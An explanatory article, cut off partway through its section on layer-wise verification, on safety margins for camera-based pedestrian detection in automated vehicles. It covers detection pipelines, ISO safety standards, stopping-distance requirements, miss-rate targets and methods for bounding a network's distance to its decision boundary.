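# Safety margins and assurance for camera-based perception in autonomous vehicles

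## What a camera perception network does, and what a margin means

Camera-based perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that turns images from a vehicle's cameras into a description of what kinds of objects are on the road and where they are. It usually uses a deep neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to labelled example images because they cannot write the function out by hand. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the network takes in camera images and outputs a list of objects or a labelled map of the image. A planning module then uses that output to decide how the vehicle should move, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the module lacks the information it needs to brake for them.

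A car that uses only a camera to sense the road is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres every second, when a pedestrian steps into its lane. Its perception network must detect the person in the camera images in time for the car to brake.

In engineering, a safety margin is the distance between a system's present state and the point at which it fails. Anyone assessing the braking system would want to know this margin for the perception network, but it is difficult to determine, partly because of what the network computes.

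### From pixels to a class and a box

An image reaches the network as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The example image in Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, while a camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels produces about 6.2 million per frame. The simplest classifier, f(x) = Wx + b, multiplies these numbers x by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each class, which gives one score per class. A deep network stacks many such layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, and also produces one score per class. In both cases, the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

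Raw scores have no fixed scale, so most networks pass them through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total: p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). Scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "lamp post" become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These values are positive and, apart from rounding, add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn against reading them as the chance that the answer is right. Softmax divides a total of one among the listed classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. With only these three classes, the network has to classify a mattress in the lane as a pedestrian, cyclist or lamp post, and may well give that class a value of 0.84.

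Classification gives one label to a whole image, so it doesn't show where a person is, which a car needs to know. Object detection gives each object a label and a box around it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, which suits areas such as drivable road that don't fit well in a box.

Detection takes more steps than the other two, and the steps matter for safety. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) follows objects through two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The first layers turn pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. The detector then lays a dense grid of candidate boxes over these maps. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet processes all 163,206 candidates, while Faster R-CNN uses a preliminary network to select 1,000. One small network adjusts the edges of each candidate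 box, and another scores the box for every object class and for a "background" class. The detector discards every candidate whose object scores all fall below a threshold (0.3 in these experiments). Where several remaining boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. The planner receives a short list of the remaining boxes with their classes and scores.

The network can lose an object at almost any of these steps. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. In both, the most common cause was that the classifier labeled a candidate box on the object as background. This accounted for about 58% of the misses in one detector and 78% in the other. These rates can't be assumed to hold for a car on sale today, since both detectors are old and COCO is not a collection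 of road scenes. Detectors without a grid of candidate boxes, which the study left out, may also fail in different proportions.

A detector gives scores only for the objects it finds, so an engineer has no score to examine for a missed pedestrian. Evaluators can count the misses on a labelled test set, but *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that they have no information about what the detector treated as background. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) changes the definition of calibration to give every discarded location a score of zero, so that misses count against the detector. A check of only the returned boxes would ignore them. This helps on test data, but there are no labels on the road, where the only traces of a missed person are inside the detector. Miller and colleagues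 suggest looking there for regions that Faster R-CNN's preliminary network rated as likely objects but that led to no detection. Misses are easier to examine in segmentation, because the pixels of an overlooked pedestrian still have scores, even though the highest is for "road" or "building".

### The decision boundary

Suppose that two numbers were enough to describe an image, say the height-to-width ratio of a shape and its contrast with the background. Each image is then a point on a sheet of paper, with pedestrians drawn as circles and lamp posts as crosses. A linear classifier draws a straight line across the sheet, and points on the same side belong to the same class (Wehrwein's lecture notes, *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*). A deep network draws a curve that can bend, fold and enclose separate regions. That curve is the decision boundary, and an image's boundary distance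 is the shortest distance from its point to the curve. The real space has six million axes instead of two, so it can't be viewed directly.

The drawing needs a second curve, which separates the real pedestrians from the real lamp posts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a similar picture, with circles, crosses and a dashed line for the true separation. Training moves the network's curve towards the true one, but the two never coincide, and the images that the network gets wrong lie in the gaps between them. A dot in one of these gaps can be far from the network's curve, in which case the network's answer for that image is very stable but wrong.

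### Training data, distribution and operational design domain

The dots that engineers use to fit the curve are the training data. They are a sample from a distribution, which describes how often each kind of image occurs in the world. For example, adults walking upright on dry pavements appear much more often than wheelchair users in sleet. Developers never have the distribution itself, so they must estimate performance from a sample. Abrecht and colleagues stress that any such estimate is approximate and may be biased if the collection favoured certain places or seasons.

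Developers also describe in words where the system is meant to work. This description is called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, whose vocabulary the car industry uses, defines it to cover geography, weather, time of day, and road and traffic features. One driving feature may be designed for traffic jams on motorways, another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A simple ODD might be "urban roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h". But the network receives pixels, and a list of conditions doesn't determine which pixel arrays it will receive.

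An object can therefore be inside the ODD but poorly covered by the training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may never have learned that sign because only a handful of training images show it. The network can also fail on a sign because of how the engineers tuned it during training. Datasets also go out of date. Abrecht and colleagues point out that electric scooters arrived after many detection datasets were complete, and that a detector trained on those datasets would generally class the rider as a pedestrian.

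### Who is driving

The camera's importance depends partly on whether a human is also responsible for watching the road. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and the human is driving the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must cope without that help. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation on this scale, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

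"Role" means what the design expects of a person. Under SAE's definition, a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver and is still formally the fallback. So a network with a given miss rate can be a useful addition to a car with emergency braking, where a human should already be braking, but unacceptable in a driverless taxi. A margin that is adequate for the car may therefore be inadequate for the taxi.

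### Why ordinary verification does not carry over

Engineers normally verify safety-critical software against a specification, a statement of what the output must be for every permitted input. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for electronic systems, builds on this practice. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs, between one and two metres tall, would exclude a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair, a man bending over a dropped bag and a woman half hidden by a van. Each change made to include them would also admit a few statues and shop dummies. A definition for a camera would also have to cover weather, light and viewing angle, as *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception through simulators, observes.

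The training set cannot replace the missing specification because it is finite and perhaps unrepresentative, while a specification also covers cases nobody has collected. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. By this measure, they estimated that about half the methods remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, almost all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A perception network usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. Later standards address machine learning more directly, but they still do not define what counts as a pedestrian.

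Mathematical proof doesn't avoid the problem either, because it needs a precise statement to prove. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also reports that verification of neural networks in general works only for networks of modest size. One alternative is to specify what the vehicle must do instead of what the network must do. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, does this by examining perception inside the complete driving loop, against a requirement on the whole system. A requirement such as "the car must not hit the pedestrian" can be checked, at least in simulation.

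Margins are another, more modest way to avoid having to define "pedestrian" in general. They only require checking whether a small change would alter the network's answer on one image that a person has labelled. This evidence can then go into the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated domain.

### Three measures

Boundary distance measures how much the input must change before the network's output changes. It matters because networks can be brittle. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network classified a monkey as a person after a guitar was pasted over it, and changes in light, weather or sensor noise can have similar effects. Measuring this distance requires a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change. Dimming the whole picture slightly and blacking out a few pixels may be equally large changes under one norm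 and very different in size under another.

Confidence concerns how far the network's score for the chosen class is ahead of the others, and how far that lead can be trusted. In the example above, the score margin between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" is 2 in raw scores and about 0.73 after softmax, so the figure is only interpretable if one knows which kind of score it uses. It also means little unless the network's confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that large modern networks are often overconfident. Engineers can correct this using held-out data, but the correction is less reliable on images unlike that data. A related technique enlarges the predicted box by an amount called a conformal margin, so that the box covers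 the real object at a chosen rate.

Familiarity is how closely an input resembles the training data, regardless of the network's answer. An input that differs from the training data, by some stated measure, is out-of-distribution (OOD). Familiarity needs to be measured because, as Henne and colleagues note, standard networks often misclassify OOD inputs with high confidence, so a high confidence score can be misleading. However, an unfamiliar input doesn't always cause a failure. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a new road sign requiring a stop for another sign that also requires one, so the car still stops. A network can also fail on an image that closely resembles its training data.

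### The comparison with a bridge

All three get some of their credibility from the load margin of a structure, and how much they deserve depends on how closely they resemble it. If a beam yields at 500 kilonewtons and the heaviest traffic puts 300 kilonewtons on it, the margin is 200 kilonewtons. Engineers calculate the first figure from mechanics and tests on steel samples and estimate the second from traffic, and both are in the same unit. In a simple beam under one kind of load, more load always means a smaller margin. A second beam of the same steel and shape will yield at nearly the same load.

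A perception network offers none of this. No theory lets us compute the true boundary between pedestrians and everything else, so we can only measure against the network's own boundary. The measurements are changes in pixel values, differences between scores or degrees of dissimilarity, and none of them converts into a probability of collision without a further argument. The reserve also need not shrink steadily. A network may stop detecting a pedestrian as the image darkens, then detect her again when it is darker still. Each value applies to a single image, and the next frame, a few hundredths of a second later, has its own. This is one reason a detection can flicker on and off while the scene barely changes. In the braking example, only one reserve has a failure point that can be calculated from physics. That reserve is the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian, minus the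 distance the car needs to stop.

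## From braking distance to a requirement on perception

When a car has to stop for a pedestrian, it keeps moving while the network detects the person, while the system reacts and while the brakes work. The detector must begin detecting the pedestrian from at least the sum of the distances travelled in these three stages. Calculating that sum turns the hazard "the car hits a pedestrian" into a requirement that engineers can test. The inputs below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would measure them on its own car.

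### The distance the car needs

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. If 0.5 seconds pass between the system's decision to brake and the moment the brakes take hold, the car travels 6.9 metres in that time. Braking at a constant 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, then takes v²/(2a) = 13.9²/14 = 13.8 metres. With no delay in detecting the pedestrian, the car would need 20.7 metres to stop.

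A single frame usually isn't enough evidence to brake, though. Detectors sometimes report objects that aren't there, and a car that braked hard for each one would risk being hit from behind. Designers therefore let the system collect evidence over several frames. In this example, it uses five frames at ten frames per second. If the pedestrian comes into view just after a frame is captured, the fifth frame showing the pedestrian arrives 0.5 seconds later.

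| Step | Assumption | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting five frames | 10 frames per second | 6.9 m |
| Delay before the brakes take hold | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| Braking to a stop | 7 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | | 27.7 m |

So the detector must have the pedestrian in view by the time the car is about 27.7 metres away. At constant speed the car covers that distance in two seconds, while a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers three metres, so the detector will often have to recognise someone who is still on the pavement. If she steps out from behind a van when the car is 15 metres away, no detector can prevent the collision at this speed. At 30 km/h, the same assumptions give a total stopping distance of 13.3 metres, so the car could stop in time.

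Late detection is more dangerous than the lost distances suggest. A car that is d metres short of the road it needs to stop hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(2ad), where a is its deceleration. One frame of delay leaves the car 1.4 metres short, giving an impact speed of 16 km/h. Five frames of delay raise it to about 35 km/h. An error in the estimated distance to the pedestrian can also leave the car short of road, which is one reason to enlarge predicted boxes by a statistical margin.

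### Misses in consecutive frames

Test results for a detector usually include a per-frame figure, such as a miss rate of 10%. Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of the five frames. At a 10% miss rate, the chance of missing her in all five depends on whether misses in different frames are independent. If they are, the chance is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one encounter in 100,000. If whatever hides her in the first frame also hides her in the next four, the chance is 0.1, or one encounter in ten.

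Most detectors will lie between these extremes. In a simple model, q is the probability that the detector misses the person again after missing her in the previous frame, so the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1 × q⁴. With q = 0.5 this is about 0.006, and with q = 0.8 about 0.04. Engineers can estimate q from labelled video by counting how often one miss follows another, but they can't estimate it from a test set of unrelated photographs, however large.

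A high q is likely because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat, against the same wall and in the same light. However, Abrecht and colleagues note that detections can also flicker. Flickering makes a long run of misses less likely, but it also makes the job harder for the tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame.

A requirement on the network has to specify the braking rule along with the miss rate, because the rule also affects how often the system brakes. A cautious designer might require a detection in all five frames. The system would then brake in only 59% of encounters (0.9⁵) if misses are independent, and in 90% if all five frames succeed or fail together. If the rule requires detections in three of the five frames, the system brakes in 99.1% of encounters with independent misses and again in 90% if the frames succeed or fail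 together.

### What the standards cover

How rare failures must be depends on how much risk is acceptable. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant, and they divide the subject by cause of failure.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. The part on early development, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), requires developers to define the system, carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and write a functional safety concept. Its scope excludes nominal performance. A network that runs as its developers built it but misses a pedestrian has no fault in this sense.

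In the hazard analysis, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability (how well people can still avert harm, C0 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this table. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding their numbers: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in town might rate S3, E4 and C3 in a driverless taxi, which gives D. If an attentive driver lowers the controllability rating to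 C2, the result is C.

ISO 21448 covers the case where the network misses her even though nothing has malfunctioned. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) aims at the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the system's performance. It applies to emergency intervention systems and to automation Levels 1 to 5, which includes both the car with emergency braking and the taxi. In the introduction, ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes of hazards and notes that this is relevant to machine learning. Developers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, look for conditions that trigger failures, evaluate known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the system after release.

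Abrecht and colleagues explain the standard's cause-and-effect model, which fits the example well. Low sun behind the pedestrian is a triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, the network's weak response to backlit people. The result is an output insufficiency, the missing box. Depending on the rest of the system, this may lead to hazardous behaviour, here the car's failure to brake. A radar that detected the pedestrian would prevent that failure, but the car in the example has only a camera.

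The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to AI components. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than an International Standard. Its clauses cover the derivation of safety requirements for AI, the design of metrics and thresholds, the life cycle of datasets, testing, measures during operation and the assurance argument that links the evidence. It concentrates on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The developer still has to work out the permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

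ISO has marked all three documents for revision, so it is worth checking the edition before citing them. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from December 2018, and the comment period on a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. ISO 21448 is in its first edition, from June 2022, and ISO began studying a new working draft on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 dates from December 2024, although one recent survey table gives 2022. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, but the two preliminary projects listed as its successors have the status "abandon", so the form of the next edition is unclear.

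### Components rated as non-critical

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that a component may need further safety work even if it has a low rating under ISO 26262. Their example is hands-off driving in a Level 2 car. The feature is meant for motorways, and a perception module determines whether the car is on one. Suppose the module mistakes a similar road close to a motorway for the motorway itself. The system offers the feature, the driver accepts and lets go of the wheel, and a badly computed path takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle.

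Their hazard analysis rates this event S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, so the rating is QM. They reason that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. The event has the same severity and controllability under ISO 21448. Because both are above zero, the developer must still assess the remaining risk, despite the low exposure rating that helped to produce QM.

The argument shows that a QM rating can't settle whether an AI component is safe enough. In emergency braking, for example, the presence of a responsible driver may lower the rating for a failure to brake, but the network misses just as many pedestrians as it would without one. Abbaspour and colleagues don't show that the module they discuss is too dangerous, because they assume for the sake of discussion that its risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

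They also show how to derive numerical requirements for the module under ISO/PAS 8800. The module should be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It should compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system should request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and controlled deceleration.

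The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If the module classifies the road as often as it computes the score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy allows 1,800 of them to be wrong. The figures agree only if an unbroken run of errors counts as one false classification, and that run could last six minutes. Abbaspour and colleagues present their list as a proof of concept, so the exact values matter little. The mismatch arises, as it did with the two probabilities for the missed pedestrian, because one figure is based on outputs and the other on events.

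### A failure rate for the detector

Setting a permitted rate starts with a limit for the whole vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues list principles for ISO 21448, including that a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces and that its safety benefits should outweigh the new risks. Developers then translate these principles into targets for classes of scenarios. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, or 10⁻⁶ per kilometre.

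Suppose, again for illustration, that a pedestrian forces an emergency stop once every 10,000 kilometres. The target then allows the system to fail in 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 0.01 of these encounters. If the car brakes on any one detection in five frames, a detector with a 10% miss rate fails in 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵ of encounters when its misses are independent, which is a thousandth of the limit. When its misses all occur together, it fails in 0.1 of encounters, ten times the limit. In the simple model, the probability of missing all five frames is 0.1 × q⁴, where q is the probability of missing a frame after missing the one before. This must not exceed 0.01, so q must not exceed 0.56. For pedestrians in view from 27.7 metres, the network may therefore miss at most 10% of frames, and after a miss it may miss the next frame at most 56% of the time.

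One event per million kilometres would be a very loose limit for hitting people. At that limit, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 10,000 kilometres a year, would have 1,000 such collisions annually. A limit a hundred times stricter lowers the maximum q to 0.18 at the same miss rate, so misses would have to be nearly independent. Engineers would probably have to lower the miss rate as well, and demonstrating rates this low requires a great many test encounters.

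A human driver relaxes the requirement, but it is hard to say by how much. If the driver brakes in time in nine of every ten cases that the network misses, the network can be allowed to fail ten times as often. The driver's success rate must be measured on those missed cases, where it may be far below the average, because some conditions, such as a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, make detection difficult for both the driver and the network.

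### Stable confidence before the stopping distance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors against a stopping distance of this kind, with a stop sign in place of a pedestrian. The group, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drove a car towards the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in the CARLA driving simulator. They used five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR), all trained on COCO. At each distance they averaged the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

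Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance as s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. With a reaction time of one second, the formula gives 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The simulations use 25.55 metres for the dry road. They describe the stop as comfortable, but the dry-road figure implies a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s², slightly harder braking than in the pedestrian example. Wet asphalt would increase the stopping distance in that example from 27.7 metres to about 54.

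The test plots average confidence against distance. A line at the stopping distance and another at a confidence of 0.75 divide the plot into four parts. The "safety quadrant" is the part where confidence is at least 0.75 while the car still has room to stop. The curve must enter this quadrant and must not drop below 0.75 afterwards, since a drop could make the car release the brakes.

The first set of simulations had 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and printed patches designed to cause detection errors. In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the curve entered the quadrant well before 25.55 metres and kept rising. Among the weather and light conditions, fog and low sun degraded detection most.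 The table shows some of the cases that Vassilev and colleagues highlight, including two in which a person drove a real car.

| Case | Stopping distance | Average confidence there | Stays above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hides sign | 25.55 m | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | 25.55 m | near 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Clear weather, sign with altered colour and texture | 25.55 m | 0.40 | about 8 m |
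| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hides sign | 25.55 m | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Real road at 25 mph, person partly hides sign | 19 m | 0 | about 13 m |
| Real road at 10 mph, person partly hides sign | 6 m | above 0.75 | about 7 m |

The ambulance alone used up the whole reserve. With a reaction time of one second, the simulated car travels 13.4 metres before it begins to brake, so recognising a sign at 13.55 metres leaves only 0.15 metres for braking, which is effectively none. In the slow real-road case, confidence first passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. A test that recorded only the first detection, or only the confidence at the stopping distance, would have passed this case despite the drop.

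In the faster real-road case, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance. Their scores were all at or near zero, so the standard deviation was low and gave no warning. Adding detectors helped as little as adding frames does when every frame fails for the same reason.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the pedestrian. A person lacks a stop sign's fixed shape and colour. CARLA's images are not photorealistic and lack the motion blur of a real camera at speed. The scenarios form a grid that gives rare weather the same weight as common weather, so the share that fails does not estimate how often detection would fail in real driving. The threshold of 0.75 is also a choice, and it applies to an average over five detectors. If four detectors find the sign with a score of 0.90 and the fifth finds nothing, the average is 0.72 and the case fails.

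The method is easy to transfer. An engineer could replace the average with the score of the detector in the car, move the vertical line to the distance at which the system must have finished collecting its frames (20.7 metres in the example) and plot the curve for pedestrians. Each recorded approach would then show whether the detector was stable early enough.

### Weaknesses as hazards and as threats

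The plot doesn't show why a curve enters the quadrant too late. Abrecht and colleagues, at the supplier Bosch, list fourteen "safety concerns", their term for the sources of a network's insufficiencies, and sort them into four groups: the open world the car drives in, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation. They start from sources because the same missing box can need different remedies depending on its cause. More training images may help if the cause is an unfamiliar coat, while a printed patch meant to fool the network may call for training on such attacks or for a second kind of sensor.

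Some of the fourteen concerns affect the miss rate itself. If nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, the measured rate is too low. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, reduces this risk by assigning each city to only one part of the data. Average metrics usually give a pedestrian at 100 metres the same weight as one at 20, but engineers need the miss rate for people at roughly the distances in the braking calculation. Similarly, standard training does not penalise mistaking a person for road more than mistaking a bus for a truck, unless developers add weights.

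Pavlitska and colleagues add deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 excludes. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, and apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to small changes. Engineers define the system once for both analyses, then list the accidents each weakness could cause and the attacks that could exploit it. They rate the accidents by severity, exposure and controllability, and the attacks by impact and feasibility.

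Heavy computing demands appear in both the hazard analysis and the threat analysis. They can slow the network and delay braking, and at 50 km/h every additional 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. An attacker could cause the same kind of delay with flickering lights, which Pavlitska and colleagues rate as a medium risk. They rate attacks on generalisation and robustness as a high risk, including a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road.

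These ratings are expert judgements, and no one can convert "high" into metres or a miss rate. ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, so applying it to weaknesses like poor generalisation stretches the standard. The combined analysis is still useful for deciding what to measure. A team that follows ISO 21448 alone would examine low sun but could ignore the sticker, even though the same lack of robustness may cause both failures. In either case, the team needs to know the smallest image change that makes the network stop detecting the pedestrian.

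## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

The size of that smallest change is the boundary distance. A one-line formula gives it exactly for a linear classifier. Deep networks have no such formula, so engineers find upper and lower bounds on the distance. Any change that flips the answer gives an upper bound, because the boundary can't be further away than a point that is already across it. A proof that no change below a certain size flips the answer gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) classify attacks on the network as giving upper bounds, formal verification as giving lower bounds, and statistical verification as giving bounds that hold with a stated probability. A safety argument that claims a margin needs a lower bound. Unless another norm is named, the distances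 below are in the L2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b for an image x and labels the image "pedestrian" when the score is positive. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. For a change of a given length, the effect is largest when δ points along w, where it equals ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −2 and the two-pixel image is x = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3, ‖w‖ is 5 and the distance is 0.6.

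The score must be divided by ‖w‖ to give a distance, because doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was. With several classes, the same formula gives the distance to the boundary with each other class, using the difference between the two classes' scores and the difference between their rows of weights. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If "pedestrian" scores 2 more than "cyclist" and 3 more than "lamp post", but the weight differences have lengths 2 and 5, then the cyclist boundary is 1.0 away and the lamp-post boundary is 0.6 away.

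In a deep network, the usual nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, so each unit is either on or off. The network is linear and the formula holds until a unit switches. A different formula then applies, and the nearest piece of the boundary may be several switches away. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, although many never occur. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, concluded that it seems computationally infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about the boundary of a large network.

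### Searching for a change that flips the answer

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it approximates the network with a linear function that has the same scores and slopes at the current image, then moves the image to that function's boundary. If the score margin is 2 and its gradient has length 4, the first step has length 0.5. Because the network is not linear, this step may not change the answer, so DeepFool repeats the process from the new image until the answer changes. The total change to the image is an upper bound on the boundary distance.

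Later attacks often start by fixing the maximum size of the change to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the image in small steps that reduce the score margin and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds that limit. Since the search can get stuck, engineers restart it from many random points. To hide a pedestrian from a detector, the search has to lower the score of every candidate box on the person below the detection threshold.

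Suppose an image is required to have a boundary distance of at least 0.5. An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.3 shows that the requirement is not met. If an attack finds nothing within 0.5, the requirement may still not be met, because a better search might succeed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust. The SoundnessBench test set, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, demonstrates this directly. Every problem in it has an input that violates the property, and its designers hid some of these inputs where PGD has difficulty finding them.

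A failed attack is more persuasive evidence of robustness when the search is longer, but longer searches take more computation. To remove easily attacked images from another of the competition's test sets, its designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 steps per image. Attacks are still the sensible first test because they work on networks of any size that allow gradients, and one success makes it unnecessary to attempt a proof.

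### Dividing the score margin by a Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the scores can change gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the image by δ never moves its list of scores by more than L‖δ‖. Let M be the score margin between the top class and a rival. The smallest score change that closes this margin lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the rival's by M/2, which moves the list of scores by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. The image change must then satisfy L‖δ‖ ≥ M/√2, so the distance to the boundary between the two classes is at least M/(√2·L).

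With the score margin of 2 from the earlier pedestrian example and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.41. A good L is hard to find. The simplest method is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 20 layers can stretch its input by a factor of 2, the product is about a million and the radius falls to 0.0000013. The smallest change an 8-bit camera can record in one colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004. This is about 3,000 times the radius, so the certificate, though correct, covers no image the camera could produce except the original.

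The product is so large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. In practice, the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, and inactive units pass nothing on. Cohen and colleagues describe such global bounds as very loose for expressive networks. A constant that applies only near one image would be smaller, but computing it exactly is intractable for general networks.

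Some researchers therefore build networks whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, so that L is at most 1 by design. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) did this for a network that judges how similar two images are. They could not certify DreamSim, the existing model for this task, because nothing limited how fast its outputs changed. So they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce DreamSim's outputs and then tuned it on human judgements. Each certificate requires only the margin and one division, with no repeated sampling. They also used what they knew about the network's final comparison to obtain a larger radius than the general formula gives.

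A team could try the same with a pedestrian detector, but the certificate would cover only the new network. The car would have to use that network, even if it misses pedestrians that the old one found.

### Bounding each layer

Formal verification starts from a precise property, such as "for every image within 0.01 of this one, 'pedestrian' has the highest score". For each unit in the network in turn, the verifier computes a range that is certain to contain every value the unit can take across all of these images. If the lowest value in the pedestrian score's range is above the highest value in every other score's range, the property holds.

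These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and feed two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The score margin is 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. Each unit ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the computed margin can fall to −0.1 and the proof fails. But the two units can't both be positive. If the verifier treats x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases, one unit is zero in each, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the property holds.

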